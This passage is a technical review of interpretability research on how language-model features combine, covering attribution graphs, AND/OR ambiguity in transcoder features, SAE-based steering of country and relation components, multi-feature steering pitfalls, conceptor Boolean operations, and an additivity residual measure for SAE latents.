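Some replacements changed the answer only when the researchers injected the new features more strongly. In these cases, the new place was not a US state. The researchers suggest that features for such places fit less naturally into the circuit. One possible reason is that the prompt contains the word "state", which may favour the capitals of US states regardless of the other features.

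Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pair of routes in a smaller, 18-layer model, which completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. One route started from "plays" and "sport" and raised the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other started from "Michael Jordan" and led to basketball features, which raised the "basketball" logit and lowered the "football" logit. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group of features strongly affected the "basketball" logit and had less effect on the other group. Both groups had direct edges to that logit. Because the two contributions can add, at least part of the combination needs no feature that detects the pair.

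### AND and OR look alike in the graph

The graph can't show whether a feature such as "say Austin" needs both of its inputs. Suppose it receives 3 from "Texas" and 3 from "say a capital". A transcoder feature outputs its total input if that exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 4 the feature needs both inputs, but with a threshold of 2 either is enough. In both cases the graph would show two edges of 3 and an activity of 6.

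| Change | Total input | Activity with threshold 2 | Activity with threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| "Texas" set to zero | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "Say a capital" set to zero | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Texas" reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four rows are the four-case test. If the readout is whether the feature is active, the interaction is −1 for the lower threshold (OR) and 1 for the higher one (AND). If the readout is how strongly the feature is active, the interaction is 0 for the lower threshold, because the inputs add above it.

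The last row matters because *Circuit Tracing* often suppresses a group by reversing the sign of its activity. An input of 3 then becomes −3 and cancels the other input, so even a feature that needs only one of them becomes inactive. The negative values that Lindsey and colleagues used could have the same effect. Their results show that both inputs matter to "say Austin", but either an AND or an OR could produce those results. To tell the two apart, they would have to set each group to zero separately and then both together.

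The method also can't show a feature changing what the model attends to, because Ameisen and colleagues keep the original attention weights both in the graph and during their interventions. When they suppressed one feature and measured the effect on another, the results had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. Predictions of how a change spreads through the network were reasonably good one layer later but became much worse over many layers. An AND or OR inferred from the graph would therefore need testing in the original model.

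A feature's description isn't enough to tell how it combines with other inputs either. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied circuit tracing to GPT-2 Small with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. One influential feature seemed to compare numbers, judging by the texts that activated it most strongly. But when the researchers varied the starting year, the feature promoted large numbers regardless of that year, such as 62 when the starting year ended in 90.

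### Replacing Dallas in an open model

In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) compared the Dallas prompt with its Oakland counterpart in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. Of the 39 influential features he chose from the Dallas graph, 25 behaved the same way on the Oakland prompt. These came from earlier layers (6.3 on average) and included features for "capital", "state" and "containing". The other 14 came from later layers (16.4 on average), and most of them promoted a particular word, as in "say Austin" or "say Texas".

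Birardi concludes that early layers build a structure common to both prompts and late layers specialise in the answer. But the two prompts share most of their words, so early features that respond to those words would match anyway. He used one pair of prompts and did not intervene on the model. His results reproduce the outline of the circuit in Claude, with separate features for the state, the relation and the answer, but they don't show that these features cause the answer.

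*ADAG* (2026), which presents an automatic method for describing attribution graphs, reports output probabilities for the Austin prompt after changes to different clusters of features. The probability of "Austin" stayed above 99% for most clusters but fell to 2.6% for one labelled "Austin Dallas capital". The most likely output was then "0" (66%), followed by "S" (16.7%) and "Sac" (11.5%), presumably the start of "Sacramento". The change therefore disrupted the answer more than it redirected the model to another capital.

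The labels in these graphs are easy to misread. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) lists features from a graph of the Dallas prompt. The one for "capital" responds to the word in its financial sense, as in loans and capital markets. Another promotes the word "governor" after names of states. Both are active on the prompt, but neither represents the relation between a state and its capital city.

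### Components for countries and relations

Each of these graphs describes a single prompt. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on the capital, currency and main language of each of ten countries, and it answered all 30 questions correctly. They used an SAE with 16,384 latents at each layer.

For each fact, Deng and colleagues gave the model three examples and an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital city of China is". They selected latents that were among the five most active at any token, and linked two latents in adjacent layers if their activity across the tokens correlated above 0.9. After removing latents active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each group that was still linked as a component. Usually only two or three components had a large effect on the output when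 set to zero. The components for one country were very similar whichever fact the prompt asked for, so they defined "China" as the latents common to all three of its prompts. Similarly, they defined "capital", "currency" and "language" as the latents common to each relation's prompts across countries.

To test the components, they switched to direct questions without examples. They set the latents for the country or relation in the question to zero and raised the latents for a different country or relation. Changing the country succeeded if the model answered the same question about the new country, and changing the relation succeeded if it gave a different fact about the same country. For example, when they combined a question about China's currency with the components for Nigeria and "capital", the model gave "Abuja" a probability of 70% and "Lagos" 25%.

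| Success rate | Capital | Currency | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country changed | 98% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Relation changed | 100% | 85% | 95% | 93% |
| Both changed | 100% | 77% | 93% | 90% |
| Product of the first two rows | 98% | 79% | 91% | 89% |

The last row is the rate expected if the two changes failed independently. It is close to the observed rate for every relation, so changing both parts together created little extra difficulty. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the average rates were 93% for changing the country, 97% for changing the relation and 92% for changing both.

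These are best-case figures, because Deng and colleagues chose the steering strengths that gave the highest success rates on the same tests. The strengths for changing both parts also differed slightly from those for changing one. Success fell from 96% to 22% when the new country's latents were raised by 25% of their highest observed activity instead of 10%. The scoring was lenient, because any short answer that contained a correct one counted. In one test aimed at Nigeria's capital, the most likely next token was "Lagos", and the full answer named both Lagos and Abuja. A few changes of country were also trivial, because the accepted language is the same for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States.

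The components still did better than single latents. Using only the most influential latent for each country and relation gave 83% for countries, 83% for relations and 75% for both. The components were also fairly specific. When Deng and colleagues set the components for one fact to zero, the model still answered nearly all questions about other countries and relations correctly, and its accuracy on a separate translation task fell only to 93%.

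### Countries early, relations late

Eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer. The China component runs through almost the whole network, while the Nigeria component ends around the middle. The components for "capital", "currency" and "language" lie mostly in the last quarter to half of the layers, and their later latents had larger effects than their earlier ones.

This seems to contradict Birardi, who found features for the relation in early layers, but the two probably measured different things. A feature that responds to the word "capital" can appear as soon as the model processes that word, but Deng and colleagues' relation components act more like the "say a capital" group in Claude, which promotes answers of the right type. Birardi's features that promote particular words were in later layers too.

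The order is consistent with a model that first gathers information about a country and then selects the requested part. But depth alone doesn't establish this sequence, because both components could add to the same logits without one acting on the other's output.

### Intersection or lookup

A model could combine an entity and a relation in two ways. In an intersection, the entity promotes everything associated with it and the relation promotes every answer of the right type, so multiplying their probabilities favours a word that fits both. In a lookup, a component such as a threshold neuron responds to the pair and promotes the stored answer.

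Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both intersection and addition of features when it adds 36 and 59. Ameisen and colleagues found features that are active only for particular combinations of digits, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and that promote a sum ending in 5. The model needs these intermediate features because one feature can't detect a sum directly from the digits. Suppose a single feature were active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its total input over these two problems would equal its total over 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four digits contribute. At least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 would therefore exceed the feature's threshold, so it would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

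After the lookup produces "ends in 5", the model combines that result with a separate estimate that the sum is about 92. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the last step works like an intersection. When the researchers reversed the features for the final digit of 36, the model output 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong final digit.

Recalling facts about countries doesn't necessarily require this kind of lookup. The digit 5 has no special tie to 6 or 9, but "Beijing" is associated with both China and capitals, so adding the two associations may be enough. The errors that Deng and colleagues observed show that both associations exist separately. When they set "China" to zero, the answer changed from "Beijing" to other capitals, led by "Madrid" at 39%. When they set "capital" to zero instead, "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai" each received 5–7%. However, they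 had chosen components partly because removing them changed the output in this way, so the pattern is less surprising than it looks.

In these results, the probability of "Beijing" was 97% with both components, 6.4% without "capital" and below 5% without "China". They don't include the probability with neither component, but whatever that value is, the interaction is at least 0.85 on the probability scale. This rules out an additive effect on probabilities, but additive effects on logits could produce the same numbers.

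Deng and colleagues also tested translations of English words and transformations of English verbs. Changing the relation worked 98% of the time for Spanish, French and German translations, but never for synonyms or antonyms, even when they tuned the strength for each relation separately. They point out that capitals or German words form a class that a component can promote, whereas almost any word is a synonym of some other word. These failures support an intersection, because intersecting with a class that contains almost every word would rule out almost nothing. But the components for verbs were poor in general. Removing them also reduced accuracy on the other tasks, and the past tense failed almost completely even though past-tense forms do make up a class.

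One success is harder to explain as an intersection. When the researchers replaced China with Nigeria in the question about language, the model gave "English" a probability of 71% and "Yoruba" 5.6%. Yoruba is much more closely associated with Nigeria, so the answer looks like a stored fact. But English is also the more common answer to questions about languages, so the "language" component might promote it more.

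Comparing "Abuja" with "Lagos" could distinguish the two accounts. When asked for Nigeria's capital, the model assigned a probability of 85% to "Abuja" and 11% to "Lagos". With the "capital" component set to zero, it assigned them 3.4% and 17%. The component thus added about 3.7 to the log-odds of "Abuja" against "Lagos". If the component promotes all capitals alike, it should add about the same amount when the "Nigeria" component is set to zero. If the model instead looks up "Nigeria" and "capital" as a pair, the "capital" component should add much less without "Nigeria".

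## Steering a model with several features at once

The experiments with country and relation components replaced concepts that were already in the question. In most steering experiments, the experimenter adds directions for concepts that the prompt does not call for.

### "River overflow" and "love of coffee"

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a model to describe such directions in words. They used Google's open model Gemma 3 27B and an SAE for its layer 16. They gave the model a fixed prompt asking which concept was present, and added one latent's direction to the activations at the end of the prompt. This direction was the model's only information about the latent. They fine-tuned the later layers on 48,000 latents and their descriptions, so that the model would produce a short label such as "overflowing". For latents not used in training, 52–81% of the labels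 agreed with the reference descriptions, depending on the test set. Without fine-tuning, at most 2.5% did.

Next, they added two directions together. The table lists the seven pairs they present.

| Labels of the separate directions | Label of the sum |
|---|---|
| river names and descriptions; overflowing | river overflow |
| love and enthusiasm; coffee and its contexts | love of coffee |
| coffee and its contexts; morning time | morning coffee |
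| firmware updates and security; version numbers | software version numbers |
| exhaustion and fatigue; deadlines and timeframes | deadlines and exhaustion |
| fragrant scents and aromas; coffee and its contexts | coffee and its aroma |
| symptoms of conditions; assessment and assessment tools | assessment and symptom |

These are selected examples, and Meng and colleagues give no success rate for pairs in general. The examples combine concepts in different ways. "Morning coffee" is an intersection in the ordinary sense, since it is coffee and it belongs to the morning. "Love of coffee" is a relation between two things, and the sum of the vectors does not specify which one is the object. The model must have supplied that, presumably from what people usually write. "Deadlines and exhaustion" just lists both concepts.

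If the features are properties of a text, such as being about coffee or expressing love, all seven labels count as intersections, because a text about the love of coffee has both properties. The examples show that the fine-tuned layers can recover both features from a sum, but not that the original model would form a narrower concept from them. Fine-tuning trained the model to give one short label, which favors phrases that combine both concepts. A model given the words "river" and "overflowing" in its prompt could easily produce "river overflow" too.

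A stronger test would choose pairs at random and have judges pick the two original labels from a long list. For single latents, Meng and colleagues used another language model as the judge, but it would be too lenient for this test. It accepted any label that was broader or narrower than the reference or closely associated with it, so it would probably have accepted "coffee" as a description of "love of coffee".

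### How strong is a sum?

Researchers who compare steering with one feature to steering with several must choose how strongly to add each feature. Suppose two feature directions are perpendicular and a single feature is normally added at a strength of 1.

| What the experimenter keeps constant | Strength of each direction | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each direction | 1 | 1.41 |
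| Total of the two strengths | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Length of the sum | 0.71 | 1 |

Adding two steering directions at full strength produces a vector longer than either one alone, so a new effect may be due to the extra length. Scaling the directions down reduces that length, but an effect may then be missing because each direction is weaker, so no choice of strength rules out both problems.

Meng and colleagues kept the total steering strength constant. They gave a single direction 0.2 times the average length of the activations, and each direction in a pair 0.1 times that length. The sum of two perpendicular directions would be about 29% shorter than a single direction, so extra length can't explain "river overflow".

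If the directions for "coffee" and "morning" overlap, adding "coffee" to "morning" also adds some extra "morning". When two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of *r*, their sum has length √(2 + 2*r*), and its component along each of them is 1 + *r*. An apparent effect of combining two features might therefore come from a larger dose of one of them.

### Three features that seemed to replace one another

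Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the steering strength and the number of features separately. They steered single features, sets of three features and random directions, each at several strengths. They mainly used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and the features were sparse-autoencoder latents at layer 20.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three latents that were more active when the model answered introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, than when it answered practical ones. Based on the texts that activated them most, these latents seemed to represent the philosophy of mind, an AI's disclaimers about having no feelings, and wonder at the cosmos. They then steered the model on three introspective prompts and three practical ones, which asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions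 for changing a flat tyre.

Subtracting 500 units of any one of these features left the practical answers intact. When 500 units of all three were subtracted, some answers were still laid out like a recipe but had meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of content. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the features can substitute for one another but are jointly necessary for writing text with real content.

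The three directions overlap a little, with pairwise cosine similarities of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. The sum of their unit vectors therefore has length 1.91, compared with 1.73 if they were perpendicular. Subtracting 500 units of each shifts the activations by about 955 units, so a fair comparison uses other vectors of about that length.

| What they subtracted | Length of the vector | Answers with placeholder codes |
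|---|---|---|
| The three chosen features, 500 units each | 955 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Random directions, 50 in all | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features, 500 units each | 940–965 | 0 of 360 |

The other sets consisted of latents that were active on practical prompts and overlapped no more than the chosen ones, so neither the length of the vector nor the number of features is enough to explain the codes. But only seven answers contained codes, four of them from the recipe prompt, and the 95% confidence intervals for the three features (4.8–18.7%) and for the philosophy feature alone (0.2–6.0%) overlap. A separate check for other kinds of damage, word loops and very short answers, flagged 8–54% of the answers with the other sets and only 4% with the chosen one, so the chosen features were unusual in the kind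 of damage they caused but did not stand out for causing it more often.

The claim that the features are jointly necessary goes beyond the evidence. The average activity of the philosophy feature was only about 12 units higher in introspective answers than in practical ones. If the SAE's directions have length 1, as is common, subtracting 500 units does much more than remove the feature, which is probably barely active in a soup recipe anyway. The steered activations were 1.5 times as long as the normal ones and had a cosine similarity of only 0.64 with them. The model may never reach such a state in ordinary use, so its failure there doesn't show that it needs these features to write a recipe. A better test would be to set all three latents to zero and check whether the model can still write the recipe.

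Steering with random directions of this length reduced the variety of words in the answers to 65% of normal, as much as steering with the philosophy feature did. A researcher who compared the steered model only with an unsteered one would attribute all of the lost variety to the chosen concept.

The results for other models were mixed. In Gemma 2 2B, adding 200 units of each of three features made 58% of practical answers degenerate. Adding 200 units of just one feature did not cause this damage, and random vectors as long as the sum affected only 1.7% of answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting 10 units of each of three features damaged 21% of practical answers, while subtracting 10 units of one feature damaged none. But when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted 17.9 units of that one feature, to match the length of the sum, it damaged 12.5% of answers and reduced the variety of words as much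 as subtracting all three did. The length of the vector could therefore explain most of the joint effect in Llama.

### When a larger dose looks like an interaction

Adding three features to Qwen together made philosophical words such as "consciousness" or "reality" common in its practical answers. This is not clear evidence of an interaction, because a larger amount of the philosophy feature alone also made them common. The words appeared in 32 of 36 answers (89%) with 500 units of all three features, and in none of 45 with 500 units of the philosophy feature alone. With 1,000 units of that feature alone, they appeared in 25 of 45 answers (56%).

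We can treat those 1,000 units as two identical features with 500 units each. Neither has any effect alone, but together they put philosophical words into 56% of the answers. The four-case test then gives an interaction of 0.56, although only one concept is involved, probably because the words appear only above a certain dose. Two different features can produce the same result, so a positive interaction in how often a word appears is weak evidence that the model has combined their meanings.

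Steering with all three features still produced more philosophical words than steering with the single feature at about the same vector length. The combination may have caused this, or one of the other two features may promote these words more strongly than the single feature does. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing each of the three features alone at that length.

A count of philosophical words is also a poor measure of the quality of the text. The usual check for broken output, which looks for repeated words, long runs of one character and very short answers, flagged none of the 36 answers. Yet their vocabulary was only 35% as varied as normal, and none met Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's stricter standard for intact text, which requires varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase. Someone who relied only on the count of philosophical words and the usual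 check would wrongly report a successful blend of cooking and philosophy.

The probability the unsteered model assigns to the text is a poor substitute. It can be high for repetitive text, because each repetition is easy to predict, and low for a change of style, because the unsteered model would not have written that way. One such score flagged the answers with placeholder codes but rated recycled phrases higher than real changes of style.

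Adding a feature can bring its vocabulary into a model's text while leaving the text coherent, at least when only one feature is added. In Llama, adding 10 units of a feature for scientific and AI-related language put its vocabulary into 50–80% of practical answers. The variety of words was slightly above normal, and 83% of the answers were intact. Adding 10 units each of this feature and two others reduced the variety to 42% of normal, whereas adding 17.9 units of the first feature alone reduced it only to 79%. The length of the added vector therefore does not explain the joint effect, although it does when the features are subtracted.

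The behaviour associated with a feature can also change with steering strength. One feature in Gemma seemed to represent AI disclaimers, which appeared in 97% of the model's unsteered answers to introspective prompts. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted 200 units of the feature, disclaimers fell to 61%, the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, and the text remained as varied as before. Someone who had only the label "AI disclaimer" could not have predicted this, or what the feature would contribute to a combination at that strength.

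### Additive effects on entangled concepts

Steering one concept can also change others. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes independent concepts from disjoint ones. Two concepts are independent if steering one leaves the other unchanged. They are disjoint if the effect of steering both equals the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction in the four-case test is zero.

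Suppose that we measure how strongly the model represents "science", and that steering has one of the following effects on this measure.

| Science feature alone | Positive-sentiment feature alone | Both | Independent? | Disjoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0 | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| +3 | +1 | +4 | No | Yes |
| +3 | 0 | +5 | Yes, when steered singly | No |
| +3 | +1 | +6 | No | No |

In the second row, someone who wanted a scientific text and steered only for a positive tone would get an unwanted side effect. They could still predict the result of steering with both features, because the side effect adds in the same way as the intended effect.

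Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate about 383,000 English sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain. One example is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", which is active, present, positive and scientific. They could vary how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and from Gemma 2 2B.

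The SAEs separated the concepts well by the usual correlational measures. Most latents carried information about only one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents. For each value of a concept, Mueller and colleagues then chose the latent that appeared to influence it most and set this latent to five times its highest activation in the training data. They measured the effect with linear probes that read the four concepts from the model's final layer.

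The chosen latents promoted their own concepts but also changed unrelated ones. For each concept, Mueller and colleagues divided the effect of its own latent by the sum of the effects of all the latents for unrelated concepts. The average scores for the SAEs and models were between 0.21 and 0.42. These scores are less bad than they look because the denominator is a sum. Science has seven unrelated values (two each for voice and tense, and three for sentiment), so a score of 0.3 means that the latent for an unrelated value had, on average, about half as much effect on science as its own latent did. If all the latents had the same effect, the score would be 0.14.

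The joint effects, by contrast, were almost perfectly additive. When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the sum of the latents' separate effects predicted the change in a concept's log-odds with an R² of 0.93 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit. This held even for SAEs trained on data where two values had a correlation of 0.9. The concepts were therefore mostly disjoint but not independent, as in the second row of the table.

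This is good evidence that side effects can be predictable, but it doesn't confirm Mueller and colleagues' suggestion that the features act on separate parts of the activation space. A linear system is additive even for two identical vectors, since adding the same vector twice doubles its effect. Additivity was close to guaranteed for one type of SAE, because Mueller and colleagues trained it on the final layer, where the probes also measure the concepts. If a probe's score is a linear function of the activations at that layer, adding two vectors there must add their effects.

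The results for middle-layer SAEs are more informative, because the later layers could have introduced interactions but seem to have added very few. However, R² measures how well the predictions follow the overall variation in the results, so it can stay high even when there is a small but consistent interaction. The experiment also measured what a probe could detect, not what the model wrote.

Scores inside a model can add smoothly while the text changes abruptly, as when the additive scores for Austin suddenly changed the winning word. This explains how Mueller and colleagues could find almost no interaction while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found answers that broke down only under joint steering. The doses also differed. Mueller and colleagues used a strong dose, five times a latent's highest activity, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched their doses to the length of the whole activation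 vector. Later layers are much more likely to behave nonlinearly at such doses.

### Several features for the same concept

If a concept is spread over many latents, steering several of them might work better than steering one. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, probes kept improving noticeably until they used at least ten latents. In Gemma, steering with the country and relation components also worked better than steering with their most influential latents alone.

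Steering more latents does not always help. In one attempt to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer, steering one latent in layer 15 worked best with a vector about half as long as the layer's typical activations. Much weaker vectors had no visible effect, and much stronger ones produced gibberish. Steering two latents for the tower, or eight spread over four layers, barely improved a combined score for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and writing fluently. The score for mentioning the tower fell slightly.

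One possible explanation is that the latents were redundant. If steering a latent in layer 15 already activates a similar latent in layer 19, steering the second one as well mostly strengthens the same effect. The search for the best strengths was also noisy and may have missed a better combination. Steering only the earlier latent and measuring how active the later ones become would test for redundancy. If they are already as active as in a normal text about the tower, steering them too would add little.

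These results are compatible. An additional latent helps a probe if it covers cases the others miss, but it helps steering only if it changes the output in a way the first latent does not, without pushing the activations too far from normal.

### Building AND into the intervention

Adding features doesn't specify whether the result should be an AND or an OR, and subtracting a feature isn't a reliable NOT. When Meng and colleagues reversed the direction for "lessons learned", their model described it as "lesson plan". It described the reversed direction for "recent events" as "dates and years". Both descriptions were related to the original concept, but neither meant its absence.

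Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, replaced the steering vector with a matrix called a conceptor, for which earlier work had defined Boolean operations. To build one, they recorded a model's activations on many examples of a task and computed the matrix *R* of average products between every pair of coordinates. The conceptor is

*C* = *R*(*R* + α⁻²*I*)⁻¹

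where *I* is the identity matrix and α controls how much the conceptor lets through. To steer the model, they multiplied the activations **h** by the conceptor and a strength β, so that **h** became β*C***h**. This keeps the directions in which the recorded activations were large and shrinks the others. Each direction gets a factor between 0 and 1. The Boolean operations are

NOT *C* = *I* − *C*

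*C*₁ AND *C*₂ = (*C*₁⁻¹ + *C*₂⁻¹ − *I*)⁻¹

*C*₁ OR *C*₂ = NOT (NOT *C*₁ AND NOT *C*₂)

If two conceptors have the same principal directions, the operations apply to the factors one direction at a time.

| Factor in *C*₁ | Factor in *C*₂ | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

AND keeps only directions that both conceptors let through, whereas averaging keeps half of a direction that matters to just one of them.

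Postmus and Abreu tested combinations on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. One task was to give the French word for the opposite of an English word, which combines translation with finding antonyms. They built a conceptor for each part, joined the two with AND, and compared the result with the average of the two parts' steering vectors. The combined conceptor was more accurate on all three composite tasks. On French antonyms, it also outperformed a steering vector computed from examples of the composite task.

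The average of two vectors points in the same direction as their sum but is half as strong. Postmus and Abreu searched for the best overall strength for each method, so if their search covered a wide enough range, averaging did not put the vectors at a disadvantage.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of AND, because conceptors also did better on single tasks. When GPT-J had to name a country's capital, conceptors reached 82% accuracy and steering vectors 32%. For antonyms, the figures were 52% and 21%. Subtracting the average activation when computing the steering vectors raised their accuracy to 64% for capitals and 31% for antonyms. Combined conceptors may therefore outperform combined steering vectors regardless of how they are combined. Comparing AND with OR and with a plain average of the same two conceptors would show how much the Boolean operation contributes.

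In theory, too, AND on conceptors may not give the intersection of two concepts. If "Texas" and "capital" are perpendicular directions, a conceptor from texts about Texas might have a factor of 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and a conceptor from texts about capitals might have the reverse. AND would set both factors to 0.10, suppressing both concepts, while OR would set both to 0.90. The state that represents "Austin" needs both directions, so a method that uses AND has to specify whether it intersects meanings or directions.

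## Measuring how far feature effects depart from a sum

The steering experiments combined two or three features at a time, but a language model may have hundreds active on a single token. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measures how well the separate effects of 16 latents predict the effects of their combinations. The preprint appeared in October 2026 and was revised in November, so other groups have had almost no time to repeat the experiments.

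### Keeping and removing 16 contributions

Ma and colleagues run a prompt through a model up to a chosen layer and token, and use an SAE to find the 16 most active latents there. Each latent *i* contributes a vector *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ to the activations (its strength times its direction). Subtracting all 16 vectors leaves a remainder **h**₀, which contains everything else in the activations, including what the SAE fails to reconstruct. For any subset *S* of the latents, they set the activations to

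**h**(*S*) = **h**₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ, summed over the latents *i* in *S*

and let the later layers run as usual. They then record a readout *g*(*S*), such as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. With all 16 latents in place, the activations are exactly the model's own.

Sixteen latents have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 subsets. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues test 384 random subsets, keeping each latent with a probability of one half. They use 256 of these to fit an additive model

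*a*(*S*) = *c* + Σ *w*ᵢ, summed over the latents *i* in *S*

in which each latent adds a fixed amount *w*ᵢ to the readout, whichever others are present. The remaining 128 subsets show how well the model predicts new combinations. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the mean squared error of the best additive model, as a share of the readout's variance:

SAR₁ = mean of (*g*(*S*) − *a*(*S*))² / variance of *g*(*S*)

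The measure is 0 when the effects add exactly and 1 when the additive model does no better than always predicting the average. SAR₂ is the same measure for a pairwise model, which has an extra term for each of the 120 pairs.

A theorem in the paper links SAR₁ to the interaction in the four-case test. Take the interaction of two latents, average it over all subsets of the other 14, and divide by 4. The square of the result is the pair's contribution to the variance. A single latent contributes the square of half its average effect. Larger groups have interactions of their own (a three-way interaction is the change in a pair's interaction when a third latent is added), and a group of *n* contributes the square of its average interaction divided by 2ⁿ. All these contributions add up to the total variance, so

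SAR₁ = contributions of all groups of two or more / contributions of all groups

The variance divides up this neatly only because the random subsets include each latent independently of the others.

### The residual of AND, OR and exclusive or

With two features, there are only four subsets, and each is equally likely. The table gives SAR₁ for the patterns of the four-case test.

| Pattern | Variance | Interaction | Variance from the interaction | SAR₁ |
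|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 3/16 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| OR | 3/16 | −1 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Exclusive or | 1/4 | −2 | 1/4 | 1 |

For AND, the best additive model predicts −0.25 with neither feature, 0.25 with only one and 0.75 with both. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 1/16, which is a third of the variance. The additive model explains the other two thirds because adding either feature raises the readout by 0.5 on average, even though neither has any effect alone.

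OR has the same residual because squaring removes the sign of the interaction. SAR can't distinguish an intersection from a union.

The residual can also be low when two latents act as a conjunction and the others add. Suppose that two of the 16 latents raise the readout by 1 only when both are present, and each of the other 14 raises it by 1 regardless of which others are present. SAR₁ is then 0.017. If the pair raises the readout by 2 instead, SAR₁ is 0.059.

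The residuals of AND and OR differ unless the experimenter keeps each latent half the time. At a probability of 0.75, a pure AND has a residual of 1/7 and a pure OR has one of 3/5. Most subsets then lack at most one of the two features. An AND fails when either feature is removed, which an additive model captures as a separate effect of each feature. Removing one feature from an OR does nothing, so the additive model misses the loss when both are gone. Ma and colleagues raised the probability to 0.75 in nine settings, but they did so to check whether pairwise terms still improved their predictions, and the terms did in all nine.

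### Small residuals and a comparison with rotated features

The main experiments tested six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, with 1,000 prompts each. The models had to copy a repeated name, make a verb agree with its subject, choose a pronoun in a biography, recall a fact, compare two numbers, and name the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 for naming recipients in Mistral to 0.082 for choosing pronouns in Llama, so an additive model explained roughly 92–98% of the variance.

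The residual was positive in all 57 settings, which differed in model, behaviour and layer. This alone is weak evidence that the effects depart from a sum, because the residual is a squared error and cannot be negative. A control provides better evidence. When the readout was a linear function of the activations, the median residual was at most about 10⁻¹³, so the method does not by itself produce residuals of a few percent.

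Ma and colleagues also tested whether the effects of SAE latents are closer to additive than those of other ways of dividing up the same activations. They replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them with the same total, which they call a rotation. The latents had a lower residual in all 18 main settings, typically by a factor of about two. The difference was largest for pronouns in Mistral (0.024 for the latents against 0.141). For number comparison in Mistral, the residuals were almost equal (0.065 against 0.066), and the latents had a lower residual than the typical rotation on only 54% of prompts.

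This is good evidence that the latents are better building blocks than arbitrary mixtures, but the comparison may favour them. Keeping or removing a latent leaves it at its normal strength or at zero. Keeping half of the rotated vectors gives the original latents a wide range of strengths, and typically about a third of them are negative or above normal. Later layers may respond less linearly to such states, whatever the latents represent. Other learned dictionaries would be a harder test than random rotations.

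### What pairwise terms add

Adding a term for each pair improved the predictions in all 18 settings.

| Average over the 18 settings | Additive model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Rank fidelity | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Wrong direction of change | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Selection regret | 0.027 | 0.005 |

Rank fidelity measures how well a model orders new subsets by their readout, where 1 is perfect. The second row shows how often the model wrongly predicts whether a subset's readout is above or below the full set's. Selection regret is the loss from choosing the subset that the model rates highest, as a share of the range between the best and worst subsets.

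The additive model already ranked subsets well. Ma and colleagues prove that if each pair of subsets is weighted by the squared difference between their readouts, the share that the best additive model puts in the wrong order can't exceed SAR₁. The actual errors were far below this limit. For pronouns in Llama, the ordering error was 0.0036, while SAR₁ was 0.082. An additive model, which ignores interactions, may therefore be enough to find the most effective combination, but it may still miss something important about why a particular combination works.

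The models were tested on new subsets because the pairwise model, with 137 coefficients to the additive model's 17, would be expected to fit the same data better. On new subsets, superfluous terms usually make predictions worse. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the 120 pairwise terms with 120 random three-way terms. For name copying in Gemma, the ordering error was 0.0009 for the additive model, 0.0002 with pairs and 0.0015 with random triples. The pairwise model beat the typical random-triple model in all 18 settings.

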